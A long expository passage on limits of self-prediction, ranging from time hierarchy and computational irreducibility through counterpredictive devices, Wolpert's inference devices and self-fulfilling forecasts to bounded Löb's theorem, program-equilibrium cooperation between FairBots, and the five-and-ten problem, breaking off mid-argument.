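The delay lemma requires a delay of only one step. Wolpert leaves open how small the ratio of the finishing time to t can be in general, though it approaches 1 in the table. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, has general results about the separate problem of calculating a run ahead of time.

We can decide whether a program p, given its own text as input, halts within n³ steps, where n is the length of p, because we only need to run p for that many steps. Suppose a program H always answered this question in at most half that many steps. We could then write a program D that, on input p, runs H on p, loops forever if the answer is yes, and halts at once if the answer is no. We add comments to D until it is 1,000 characters long, so that its limit is a billion steps. When D is given its own text, it gets H's answer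 after at most 500 million steps. If the answer is no, D halts well within the limit, and if the answer is yes, D never halts. H's answer is wrong in both cases, so H can't exist.

This is the halting proof with a time limit added. The same idea is behind the time hierarchy theorem, by which machines given sufficiently more time can answer more questions. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a version for machines with two tapes. For example, such machines can answer some questions about inputs of length n in about n² log² n steps but not in about n² steps. The extra log² n factor is there because the proof uses a universal machine, which is slower than the machines it simulates.

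How much a simulation slows a program down depends on the design. Turing's original universal machine keeps its program and data in different places on one tape and has to move back and forth between them. Jones points out that in the worst case, the simulation takes longer than the original running time multiplied by the size of the entire data area. In languages that allow direct access to any item of data, the slowdown is usually a fixed factor for each program. Nesting simulations multiplies these factors, so three levels that each run ten times slower are a thousand times slower in total.

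Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a logarithmic factor. So no general method can predict every program's behavior much faster than running the program would. Like the halting theorem, this result leaves many individual programs easy to predict.

*Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) describes Michael Rabin's construction of a function that any program can compute quickly for only finitely many inputs. The function's value is defined as one that no short program can produce from the input within a certain time, so a fast program for the function would contradict the definition. Functions like this prove that some computations have no shortcut, but mathematicians built them for that purpose.

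### Step counts are not laws of physics

The linear speed-up theorem is a reason not to take exact step counts too seriously. If a Turing machine takes f(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for any small constant ε, another Turing machine does the same job in εf(n) + n steps. With ε = 1/10, a run of a million steps on an input of length 1,000 shrinks to 101,000 steps.

*Some Observations on Infinitary Complexity* (2018) explains that the faster machine has a much larger alphabet, rather than a cleverer method. One new symbol stands for a long string of the old ones, so the machine can process the whole string at once. For example, a cell that holds ten bits needs 1,024 symbols. The theorem counts reading one of 1,024 symbols as a single step, just like reading one of two, but a physical device would need more elaborate parts to tell 1,024 symbols apart. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm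 for All Well-Defined Problems* calls the theorem "cheating somewhat" and excludes it by measuring all programs on the same machine.

Making the machine's program bigger is much less effective at speeding up computation. *Program-Size Versus Time Complexity, Speed-Up and Slowdown Phenomena in Small Turing Machines* (2011) compares machines with two symbols and two, three or four internal states. Machines with more states mostly took longer to compute the same functions. Going from three states to four produced faster programs for only three of the sampled functions, fewer than one in a hundred. Those programs were on average 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

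The computer in the table would also look faster if its parts could write four bits per step. Its delay would fall from four steps to one, and it would describe every past state instead of one in four. These numbers depend on what counts as a step, but the delay lemma holds regardless, because even the faster computer completes each description after the state has passed.

A better program can also be faster by more than a constant factor. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, another is enormously faster on nearly all inputs. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) notes that these problems, too, are artificial.

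### Shortcuts and runs that nobody can skip

We can find the state of the four-bit counter after a million steps without going through each step, by adding a million to its starting value and taking the remainder after division by 16. Stephen Wolfram conjectured in the 1980s that most systems with complex behaviour have no such shortcut, so finding their state at step n requires going through all the earlier steps. He called this property computational irreducibility.

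Computational irreducibility is hard to define. Zwirn and Delahaye imagine a program that passes through states slightly different from the system's own and corrects the difference at the end. This program never visits the system's actual states, but it is hardly a shortcut. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) raises the further possibility of a calculation that follows an entirely different route and still takes as long as the original. Zwirn and Delahaye propose a definition that allows for small departures from the original path, and they prove that if a system is irreducible in their sense, no computation of its state at step n can be faster than simulating it.

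Irreducibility in this sense is a property of an endless series of steps. Any single result has a trivial shortcut, a program that prints it, although someone must first find the result. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) argues that Wolfram's idea should still apply to one run from one starting state, for which the usual measures of complexity are unsuitable. It also raises the question of whether no shortcut exists or one exists but is unknown.

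The best-known candidate is Rule 30, which acts on an endless row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell becomes black in two cases: if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose centre column looks random. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* reports that the first billion cells of that column include 500,025,038 of one colour and 499,974,962 of the other.

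One of the prize problems, announced in 2019 with a reward of $10,000, is to determine whether finding the nth cell of the centre column takes an amount of work at least proportional to n. Running the rule in full takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for the millionth cell. A proof would therefore rule out only shortcuts that need far less work than the full run, and in 2019 nobody had proved even this. According to MathWorld, Erica Jen proved in 1990 that the colours of two neighbouring columns, taken together, never settle into a repeating cycle. This rules out the kind of shortcut that works for the four-bit counter, but not every other kind. People often call a system irreducible because they have found no shortcut, without a proof that none exists.

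An outside observer can predict a system without a shortcut by simulating it on a faster computer. A computer cannot run faster than itself, so it needs a shortcut to predict the result of its own run. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time could first use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to print the total, 500,000,500,000. The prediction would be correct, provided that the program then did the additions as planned. A program that runs Rule 30 to find the millionth cell could print its result early only if its author knew a faster way to find that cell.

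## Predictions that the predicted system can contradict

A program that prints its total before doing the additions doesn't change the total by printing it. But some systems react to predictions about themselves. Suppose a lamp lights up once a day, at noon, and has two buttons, "red" and "green", for predicting its colour. It accepts one press a day. The lamp shows green if someone has pressed "red", and red if someone has pressed "green" or nobody has pressed either button.

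Anyone who has to announce a prediction by pressing one of the lamp's two buttons will be wrong, because each button makes the lamp show the other colour. Yet the lamp is easy to predict, since it is deterministic and has only a handful of states. An observer who sees that nobody is near the buttons can be certain that it will show red. If Ada presses "red", Ben can be certain that it will show green, and he can say so aloud without changing the result, since the lamp responds only to its buttons.

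More computing power would not remove this obstacle. A faster computer would help someone predict Rule 30, but working out what the lamp will do takes no effort, and a computer with unlimited speed, time and memory would still have only two buttons to choose from. The delay in self-simulation isn't the problem either, because Ben's correct prediction is ready before noon.

### From Popper to Good

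Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all things at one moment could calculate the entire future. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that no machine inside the world could do this, even under classical physics, because it could not predict all of its own future states. Ismael writes in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) that Popper wanted to play down the novelty of the indeterminism in quantum mechanics.

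Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, moved the argument from machines to people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose that scientists can calculate from the state of a man's brain that he will order soup, and that any change in his beliefs involves a change in his brain. Their calculation applies to his brain before he hears the prediction. If he comes to believe it, his brain is no longer in that state, and he may order something else. The scientists could instead look for a prediction that will be correct if he believes it. MacKay replied that the man would still not be mistaken to reject it, because it holds only if he believes it.

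Rummens and Cuypers (2010), who call the problem "the paradox of predictability", conjecture that even in a deterministic universe, people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions revealed to them. The lamp lacks this control because it can only do the opposite of what is predicted.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers people who are not told the prediction. In one example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully, and so proves the agent wrong. In another, the person doesn't get even this hint. A predictor has certain information about a woman who must choose between two doors. She has the same information, can do the same calculations before she chooses, and wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. If the information implied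 that she would take the left door, she would work this out and take the right one. So the information either contains something false or doesn't imply which door she will take. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because no correct prediction can be inferred from that information.

A predictor may still succeed by knowing something that the person being predicted doesn't. Scriven compares his result with Gödel's theorem, in which adding axioms makes new statements provable but always leaves others unprovable. Similarly, additional shared information makes some new predictions possible and others impossible.

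Speed does matter in Scriven's version. A secret prediction can be correct if the predictor's computer finishes in a minute and the woman, who would need an hour for the same calculation, must choose within five minutes. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966 that his assumptions may be inconsistent. The predictor has to calculate what the woman will do, which includes her calculation of what the predictor will predict. The more one of them calculates, the more time the other needs, so perhaps no amount of time is enough for both. I. J. Good's *Free Will and Speed of Computation* (1971) is also part of this debate. The lamp avoids the problem because it doesn't have to calculate the prediction that it contradicts.

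### What the lamp implies about determinism

If the past determines the future, a predictor with complete knowledge of the past should be able to foresee everything, including the colour of the lamp. Ismael calls such a predictor a natural oracle if it is part of the universe, and calls devices like the lamp counterpredictive. Determinism clearly permits counterpredictive devices, but Ismael argues that it doesn't guarantee natural oracles.

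One reason is that no list of past events determines a future event. Something not on the list, such as a meteorite heading for the lamp, could always interfere. Only the total state of the universe determines the future, and that includes the fact that nothing else exists, which nobody inside the universe can observe. Special relativity makes the limit more definite. An event half a light-hour away at 11:00 can affect the lamp by 11:30, but nobody next to the lamp at 11:00 can know about it yet. Therefore, while an observer still has time to press a button, some of the events that determine what happens at noon are not yet in that observer's past.

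Ismael's other reason is interference. The announcement is one of the causes of the event it is about, so the predictor can't work out the colour without first working out its own announcement. More information about the past doesn't change this.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that we can learn nothing about determinism from the paradox and that missing information is irrelevant to it. His main example is a miniature world with five dominoes in a row and a heavy block. The first domino always falls and topples the next, and so on. A player has to announce a prediction about the last domino by placing the block in one of two slots. Slot 1 means "it will fall", but a block there holds the domino up. Slot 2 means "it will stand", but a block there lets the domino fall. The player knows all the laws and the whole initial state, but can't announce a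 correct prediction.

Syrakos then restates the task without the word "prediction". The player must bring about either a fallen domino with the block in slot 1, or a standing domino with the block in slot 2. The task is impossible because the laws of this world rule out both outcomes, not because they leave any outcome undetermined.

The outcome is the same if the predictor is part of the world. Syrakos imagines a computer that has an arm for moving the block and simulates the entire room, including itself. To calculate where the arm will put the block, the computer needs its own prediction about the last domino, but that prediction depends on where the arm will put the block. If the computer starts with a guess and corrects it, the corrections never end, because the guess "fall" leads to the result "stand" and "stand" leads to "fall".

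Syrakos is right that ignorance isn't needed to explain the failure. Suppose a machine always presses "red" and then prints "the lamp will show green" on a slip of paper. The machine gives the lamp a false prediction and prints a true one, and both follow from the laws and the initial state. The paradox depends on assuming that anyone who knows the future can announce it anywhere. Ismael and Syrakos largely agree about interference, and Ismael's argument about light concerns a separate limit by explaining why real observers lack the information for complete forecasts.

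A computer can sometimes predict its own future states, although Syrakos, crediting Popper, argues that none can, even when nothing contradicts the prediction. He reasons that if a computer's memory at every time t represented its memory at time 2t, then the memory at 2t would represent the memory at 4t, and so on, so a finite memory would hold infinitely many future states. But the four-bit counter from the self-simulation example does represent its future states this way if it starts at 0. Doubling its reading, and subtracting 16 if the result is 16 or more, gives its reading at twice the current step. At step 9 it reads 9, and at step 18 it will read 2. Repeating the rule gives the readings at steps 36, 72 and so on, and four bits are enough for all of them. Syrakos's argument works only against a computer that has to write out each future state in full.

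A system's ability to contradict predictions about itself does not depend on undecidability. Seth Lloyd has suggested that people feel free partly because of the halting problem, since people, considered as Turing machines, have no general method for determining whether they will ever reach a decision. Ismael replies that solving the halting problem would change nothing, because people could still use a prediction of their decision as a reason to decide differently.

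### Wolpert's inference devices

Ismael also reduces the lamp to a single question for a machine with a display, "Is the answer that is about to appear 'no'?" Whether the machine displays "yes" or "no", the other answer was correct. Wolpert based a general theory of prediction, observation and memory on questions like this in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), and simplified it in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

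Let U be the set of all possible histories of a universe, each covering all of time. An inference device is a pair of functions on U:

- The setup function X gives the way the device is set up in each history u. This can include the question it has to answer and any program or data it receives.
- The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer in u, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer occurs in at least one history.

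The setup X and the answer Y are both functions of the history because the device is part of the universe. Let Γ be any other function on U with at least two values, such as the weather at noon. The device infers Γ if for every value γ there is a setup x such that, in every history with X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ. This means that, for each γ, someone can set up the device to answer "Is it γ?" correctly.

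One of Wolpert's examples has only three histories. With the weather as Γ, it looks like this:

| History | Question (X) | Answer (Y) | Weather (Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be dry? | yes | dry |
| b | Will it rain? | no | dry |
| c | Will it be dry? | no | rain |

The device infers the weather because its answer is correct in every history. This definition of inference is loose. In this universe it never rains when someone asks about rain, so the device would be right about rain even if it always said "no". An impossibility result that holds under this definition also holds under any stricter one.

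Wolpert's first impossibility theorem is that every device fails to infer some function. For the proof, let Γ be the device's own conclusion function Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup x for the question "Is Y equal to −1?" In every history with this setup, Y(u) would have to be 1 exactly when Y(u) is −1. At least one history has the setup x, and in that history Y(u) is either 1 or −1, so the condition fails. For example, the device in the table gives the wrong answer in all three histories when the question is whether its answer will be "no".

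Like Breuer's theorem, Wolpert's needs no premise about computability. It requires only that the device gives one of two answers and that the answer is part of the history the question is about. It therefore holds in a universe with three histories and for a device that can solve the halting problem. The halting theorem covers neither case. Wolpert's theorem also holds regardless of when the device answers. Even if the device's input included the correct answer, the device would still fail to give it.

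Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that an intelligence could reliably predict everything, even in a deterministic universe. He restates the question the device cannot answer correctly in terms of the universe's physical states. Suppose we calculate which states at noon would follow from all the states in which the device is answering "yes" at 11:00. At 10:00, we ask the device whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. If the laws are reversible, so that different states never lead to the same state, this question about the whole universe is equivalent to asking whether the device will answer "no".

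For every function, some device infers it, and a single device can infer many functions. The theorem does not limit how often a device is right. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, sums up the result as "the impossibility of infallible computation". A device would be fallible in this sense even if it answered every question about planets and weather correctly and failed only when asked about its own answer.

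A second device can also predict the first, as Ben can predict the lamp after Ada has pressed a button. But two devices cannot both infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If they could, we could ask device 1 whether device 2 will say "yes", and ask device 2 whether device 1 will say "no". Device 1 is right only if the two answers are the same, and device 2 is right only if they are different, so they can't both be right. Adding a third device to supervise the other two doesn't produce an infallible system either, because the three together are another inference device, and the first theorem applies to it.

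### A predictor inside the experiment it predicts

Wolpert's theorem shows that there is a question on which a device fails, but not how to build an experiment that makes it fail. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment for any predictor with a time limit. The predictor A is a deterministic program of k bits that receives the complete written description of an experiment and must predict, within a time limit τ(k), the first bit that the experiment will record.

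The lamp needs no description of itself, because its buttons are simply about it. An experiment that is to mislead A has to give A its own description, and the recursion theorem guarantees that it can. Wani and colleagues define a compiler, a program that turns A into the instructions for an experiment. The experiment runs as follows:

1. The controller works out the experiment's own description and runs A on it. Let b be the first bit of A's output.
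2. The controller writes the opposite bit, 1 − b, into a separate register.
3. The controller runs its calculation backwards to clear its working memory, and a measurement then reads the register.

The experiment records 1 if A predicts 0, and 0 if A predicts 1. The time limit ensures that the controller receives A's output soon enough to act on it. Without a limit, A might run forever, and the experiment would record nothing.

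Self-reference requires few extra resources. The program at the centre of the construction is at most a constant number of bits longer than A. If t₀ is the total time for assembling the description and running A, the number of successive layers of operations in the circuit grows roughly as t₀ log t₀, and the number of bits or qubits (quantum bits) grows roughly as t₀. For example, a 1,000-bit predictor with a limit of k² steps may run for a million steps. Ignoring constant factors and the time for assembling the description, the circuit would then have about 20 million layers and a million bits. If A's time limit is polynomial in k, the whole experiment is polynomial too.

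Wani and colleagues propose a physical version that uses a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which splits the path of a single photon in two and rejoins the paths in front of two detectors. A phase shifter on one path determines which detector clicks. The controller sets the phase to 0 or π, whichever makes A's prediction wrong. It must do so before the photon reaches the phase shifter, so if the controller needs a microsecond, the photon has to be delayed by about 200 metres of optical fibre. Imperfect interference would sometimes send the photon to the wrong detector, about once in a hundred runs at a visibility (a measure of how complete the interference is) of 98 percent. Nobody has yet run the experiment. The design does not depend on quantum mechanics, since an ordinary computer could carry out the same steps.

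The result concerns the worst case. A may predict every normal experiment correctly. Another predictor can easily handle the experiment that defeats A by running A and reversing its answer, but the compiler can then produce an experiment that defeats the second predictor.

Wani and colleagues add that randomness doesn't help a predictor, because the controller reads the bit the predictor produces and records the opposite. This is true of the copy of the predictor inside the experiment, but a second copy outside, tossing its own fair coin, would be right half the time.

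They also propose a safeguard called a "Gödel-safe" architecture. It allows no path, within a single run, from the experiment's description through a predictor to any setting that affects the recorded result. It still allows feedback from sensors, and existing quantum error-correction systems already meet the condition. One suggested way to enforce the condition is to store the description in memory that the predictor can't read. That may not be enough, because a program built with the recursion theorem works out its own text without reading the memory that holds it. Cutting the connection between the predictor's output and the controls would stop the loop directly.

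### Announcements that come true

Some predictions make themselves true. If Ismael's machine is asked whether "yes" is about to appear on its display, either answer will be correct. Ismael thinks decisions are similar, since someone who decides to go for a walk makes a prediction that helps bring about the walk.

Public forecasts often affect outcomes more weakly, in either direction. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in an article on election forecasts, showed that a published forecast can be correct even though people react to it, provided the forecaster finds a number that remains correct after they react.

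Suppose that a mayor would get 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. When a forecast makes her victory look safe, some of her supporters stay at home. If the published forecast is p percent, let her actual result be

f(p) = 60 − 0.25(p − 50)

A forecaster who publishes 60 will be wrong, because the result will be 57.5. Publishing 57.5 would also be wrong, because the result would then be 58.125. To find a forecast that comes true, we solve p = f(p), which gives 1.25p = 72.5 and so p = 58. Publishing 58 lowers the result by two points, to 58. This makes 58 a fixed point of f, a number that the function leaves unchanged.

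A fixed point exists whenever the forecast and the result both lie between 0 and 100 and f is continuous (small changes in the forecast never make the result jump). The difference f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 100, so by continuity it must equal zero somewhere in that range. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this conclusion to forecasts of several quantities at once.

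The lamp has no fixed point because it has only two colours. A dimmer that responds to a forecast p by setting its brightness to 100 − p also moves against the forecast, but it has a fixed point at 50. Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if everyone in a town stays away from a beach when the forecast says that at least half of them will go, and everyone goes when it says that fewer will, the forecast is always wrong. A correct forecast may also be impossible if the range is unlimited. In one of Syrakos's examples, a quantity x always equals the announced prediction plus 1. This rule is continuous, but x has no upper limit, so it can always exceed the prediction.

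Scriven claims that a contrary person can also falsify statistical forecasts. If the forecast is that the person will choose from the first half of a list r percent of the time, the person can do so 100 − r percent of the time. But a forecast of 50 percent would come true, so this rule also has a fixed point. To falsify every forecast, the person would need a rule that jumps, such as always choosing from the first half if r is below 50 and never doing so otherwise. Reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about machines that consult them, avoid contradiction much as the 50 percent forecast does, by giving random answers with suitable probabilities.

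Even when a fixed point exists, a forecaster may not find it by trial and error. In the election, repeated corrections give 60, 57.5, 58.125 and about 57.97, each four times closer to 58 than the one before. With the dimmer, a first forecast of 60 leads to 40, then back to 60, and the forecasts alternate forever, like the guesses of Syrakos's computer. A forecaster who knows the curve can solve the equation instead. Wolpert makes a similar point against earlier writers who thought a prediction could never allow for the effect of someone learning it. Engineers routinely allow for such effects in adaptive control.

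There may also be more than one fixed point. Suppose that 5 percent of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings if the newspapers predict 5 percent, and 90 percent will if they predict 90 percent. Either forecast would be correct if published, so even a forecaster who knows exactly how withdrawals depend on the forecast needs some other basis for choosing between them.

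## What an agent can prove about its own program with limited resources

A forecaster who solves p = f(p) learns the result of the election without waiting for it. A program that has its own text can similarly look for a proof of what it will do instead of running itself. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit what such proofs can establish. Both allow proofs of any length, and the limits look different for an agent that has room only for short ones.

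The standard formal system for such proofs is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe adding and multiplying whole numbers. Let T be Peano arithmetic or a stronger theory whose axioms a program can recognise, and write T ⊢ φ if T proves the sentence φ. Numbers can encode programs, their runs, and proofs. T can therefore prove facts about programs, and its language contains a sentence □φ, which means "some number encodes a T-proof of φ".

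### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Let Con(T) be the sentence ¬□(0 = 1), which means that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is:

If T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T).

A reasoner that accepts exactly the theorems of a consistent T therefore can't prove that its own reasoning is consistent. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, observes that such a proof would be useless to anyone who doubted T, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including a statement of its own consistency. Pudlák thinks the important consequence of Gödel's theorem is that no theory can prove the consistency of all other consistent theories.

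Martin Löb's theorem, from 1955, is about individual sentences:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The sentence □φ → φ means "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem shows that T proves this sentence only when T also proves φ, although we might expect a reasoner to accept it for every φ. For example, T proves that 91 is not prime, since 91 = 7 × 13. If T also proved "if T proves that 91 is prime, then 91 is prime", then it would prove that 91 is prime and would be inconsistent.

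Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's. If φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to Con(T), because 0 = 1 is false. So if T proved Con(T), it would prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem has five steps:

1. By the diagonal lemma, which is the counterpart of the recursion theorem for sentences, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.
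2. Given a proof of ψ, one can construct a proof of □ψ → φ. Checking the proof of ψ also gives a proof of □ψ. Together these prove φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T ⊢ □φ → φ. Therefore T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
5. Since ψ has a proof, T can check it, so T ⊢ □ψ. With step 3, this gives T ⊢ φ.

### Ruling out short contradictions

A physical agent will never write a proof longer than its memory can hold, so it may be enough for it to know that no short proof ends in a contradiction. For a theory T, let Con_T(n) be the sentence "no T-proof of a contradiction has n symbols or fewer". If T is consistent, T proves this sentence for each particular n, since only finitely many strings need checking. But the number of strings grows exponentially with n, as Freund and Pakhomov (2017) point out in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*.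 Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings of up to 100 symbols.

Much shorter proofs exist. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved a lower bound on their length and asked whether a length polynomial in n is enough. Pudlák later showed that it is, and found sharper bounds for proofs that may use Rosser's C-rule. Once "some x has property φ" has been proved, this rule allows a name for such an x to be introduced and used in the rest of the proof without repeating φ.

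| Proof system | The shortest T-proof of Con_T(n) has at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0 that depends on T | a polynomial in n |
| With the C-rule | a constant times n/(log n)² | a constant times n |

The n^ε bound holds for every consistent theory if it includes a certain weak arithmetic and a program can recognise its axioms in polynomial time. The upper bounds hold for theories that have finitely many axioms and can encode finite sequences of their objects. The polynomial bound also holds for Peano arithmetic and ZFC, which have infinitely many axioms. For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the C-rule lower bound is about 2,500 symbols and the upper bound is about 1,000,000.

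The short proofs depend on a definition of truth. By Tarski's theorem, T can't define truth for all sentences of its language, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity. A proof of n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity. T can therefore prove that the axioms in such a proof are true, that each step preserves truth, and that the last line is not a contradiction.

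For the lower bound, let δ(n) be a sentence that means "δ(n) has no T-proof of n symbols or fewer". If δ(n) had such a proof, T could verify this proof and so refute δ(n), which would make T inconsistent. So δ(n) is true, and all its T-proofs are longer than n symbols. Pudlák shows that T has a short derivation of δ(n) from Con_T(n). A very short proof of Con_T(n) would therefore give a proof of δ(n) with at most n symbols, which is impossible.

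The lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem. If T proved that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction, it could derive Con_T(n) for a particular n by substituting n. This would add only an amount proportional to the number of digits in n to the length of the general proof, so for large n the total length would be far below the lower bound of n^ε.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers whether these finite statements could reassure a sceptic who doubts Peano arithmetic but trusts a weaker theory S. A proof in S that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction shorter than some enormous length n would convince her that looking for one is pointless. But Pudlák and others conjecture that the length of such proofs in weaker theories grows faster than any polynomial in n. If so, any such proof short enough for her to read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof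 itself.

Pudlák conjectured that T has no proofs of length polynomial in n that the stronger theory T + Con(T) is free of contradictions up to length n. Proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Freund and Pakhomov showed that Peano arithmetic does have such proofs for a smaller extension of itself, which adds a "slow" consistency statement. This statement is weaker than Con(PA), the usual consistency statement for Peano arithmetic, but Peano arithmetic still can't prove it.

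### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Let □_k φ mean "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for this limited kind of provability. Let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If

T ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

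then there is a number k̂ such that

T ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k)

How fast f must grow depends on E(m), a number of characters that is always enough for T to prove that a given m-character proof exists. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c log k). The logarithm appears because a single proof of fixed length covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. Critch expects E(m) to be roughly proportional to m in well-designed theorem provers. In that case f only has to grow faster than log k, and f(k) = k is more than enough.

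The proof follows the five steps above and counts characters at each one. The sentence ψ becomes a formula ψ(k), which means "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Here g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Step 4 then gives a proof of ψ(k) whose length is proportional to log k. For large k, this length is less than g(k), so the proof satisfies the condition inside ψ(k).

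Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved the theorem for Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for actions and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. They proved that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for E, rather than assuming that E is linear. This degree suffices because (log k)^16 is smaller than k for all large enough k, which with base-2 logarithms means k above about 3 × 10^32. The true threshold k̂ may be far lower. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it exists but do not compute it, and Levine lists finding explicit bounds as an open problem.

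### Two programs that read each other's source code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

If the players are programs that can read each other's source code, each can base its move on the other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect if the opponent's code contained a single extra comment. Critch instead studies FairBot_k, which searches all proofs of at most k characters for a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot_k. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

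Suppose that FairBot_k plays against a copy of itself, and let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. T can prove this for all k by going through the program's code:

T ⊢ for all k, □_k p(k) → p(k)

This is the assumption of the bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k, so T proves p(k) for every k above some k̂, and both copies cooperate.

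Any sufficiently short proof about the outcome is enough for FairBot_k, and the argument behind Löb's theorem provides one, so FairBot_k doesn't have to retrace its opponent's search. If each program ran the other instead, the regress would be endless, just as Jones's program that runs its own text never halts. (Levine mentions a way around this, in which each program occasionally acts without running its opponent.) Most people still expect each program to wait for the other until both run out of budget. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, all of them at first either gave the wrong answer or argued for the right one incorrectly.

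If k is too small, both copies defect and get 1 point each instead of 2. A proof of p(k) contains p(k) itself, which has to name the programs, so any budget smaller than the length of p(k) is too small. With such a budget, FairBot_k also defects against a program that always cooperates. But it is never exploited at any budget, because if the opponent defects, the sentence "the opponent cooperates" is false, and a theory that proves only truths cannot prove it.

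The theorem can lead agents to defect as well as to cooperate, depending on which action a proof triggers. Duclaux and colleagues also study CupodBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument, two copies of CupodBot both defect if their budgets are large, but they would both cooperate if their budgets were too small to prove anything.

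Critch proved that two different programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does, provided that both budgets are large enough. Each program must also allow longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. If E is linear, the extra length must grow somewhat faster than the length of the opponent's code.

These results are about what the programs would do if someone could run them. Searching all strings of up to k characters is infeasible for any realistic k, so Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes by proving theorems about the programs.

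### Proving that a search fails

A program may also need to prove that a search finds nothing, and that proof can be longer than the proofs the search covers. Suppose a program searches for a proof in the theory T, of at most k characters, that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and T would have proved something false. So if T proves only true sentences, the program finds nothing and defects. "This program defects" is then true but has no proof in T of k characters or fewer. Adding a few lines to a proof that the search fails would prove this sentence, so a proof that the search fails can't be much shorter than k characters. The halting argument with a clock uses the same construction.

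This leaves some outcomes unknown. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with FairBot_k, because FairBot_k is not CupodBot and the search fails. FairBot_k cooperates in return only if it can prove within k characters that a search with budget k fails. But a proof that FairBot_k is CupodBot would lead to a contradiction, so ruling out such a proof is about as hard as proving Con_T(n) for n close to k. Duclaux and colleagues report that nobody knows whether their theory can prove Con_T(n) in about n symbols. If it can, both programs may cooperate, and if it can't, FairBot_k defects against a program that cooperates.

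### The five-and-ten problem

The reasoning that lets two FairBots cooperate can also lead an agent to a bad choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent has its own source code, A, and the source code of its universe, U. U outputs 10 if A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5.

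The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none before its search ends, it takes the $10. This looks sensible, since $5 is not in fact the better choice. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5.

To see why, let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

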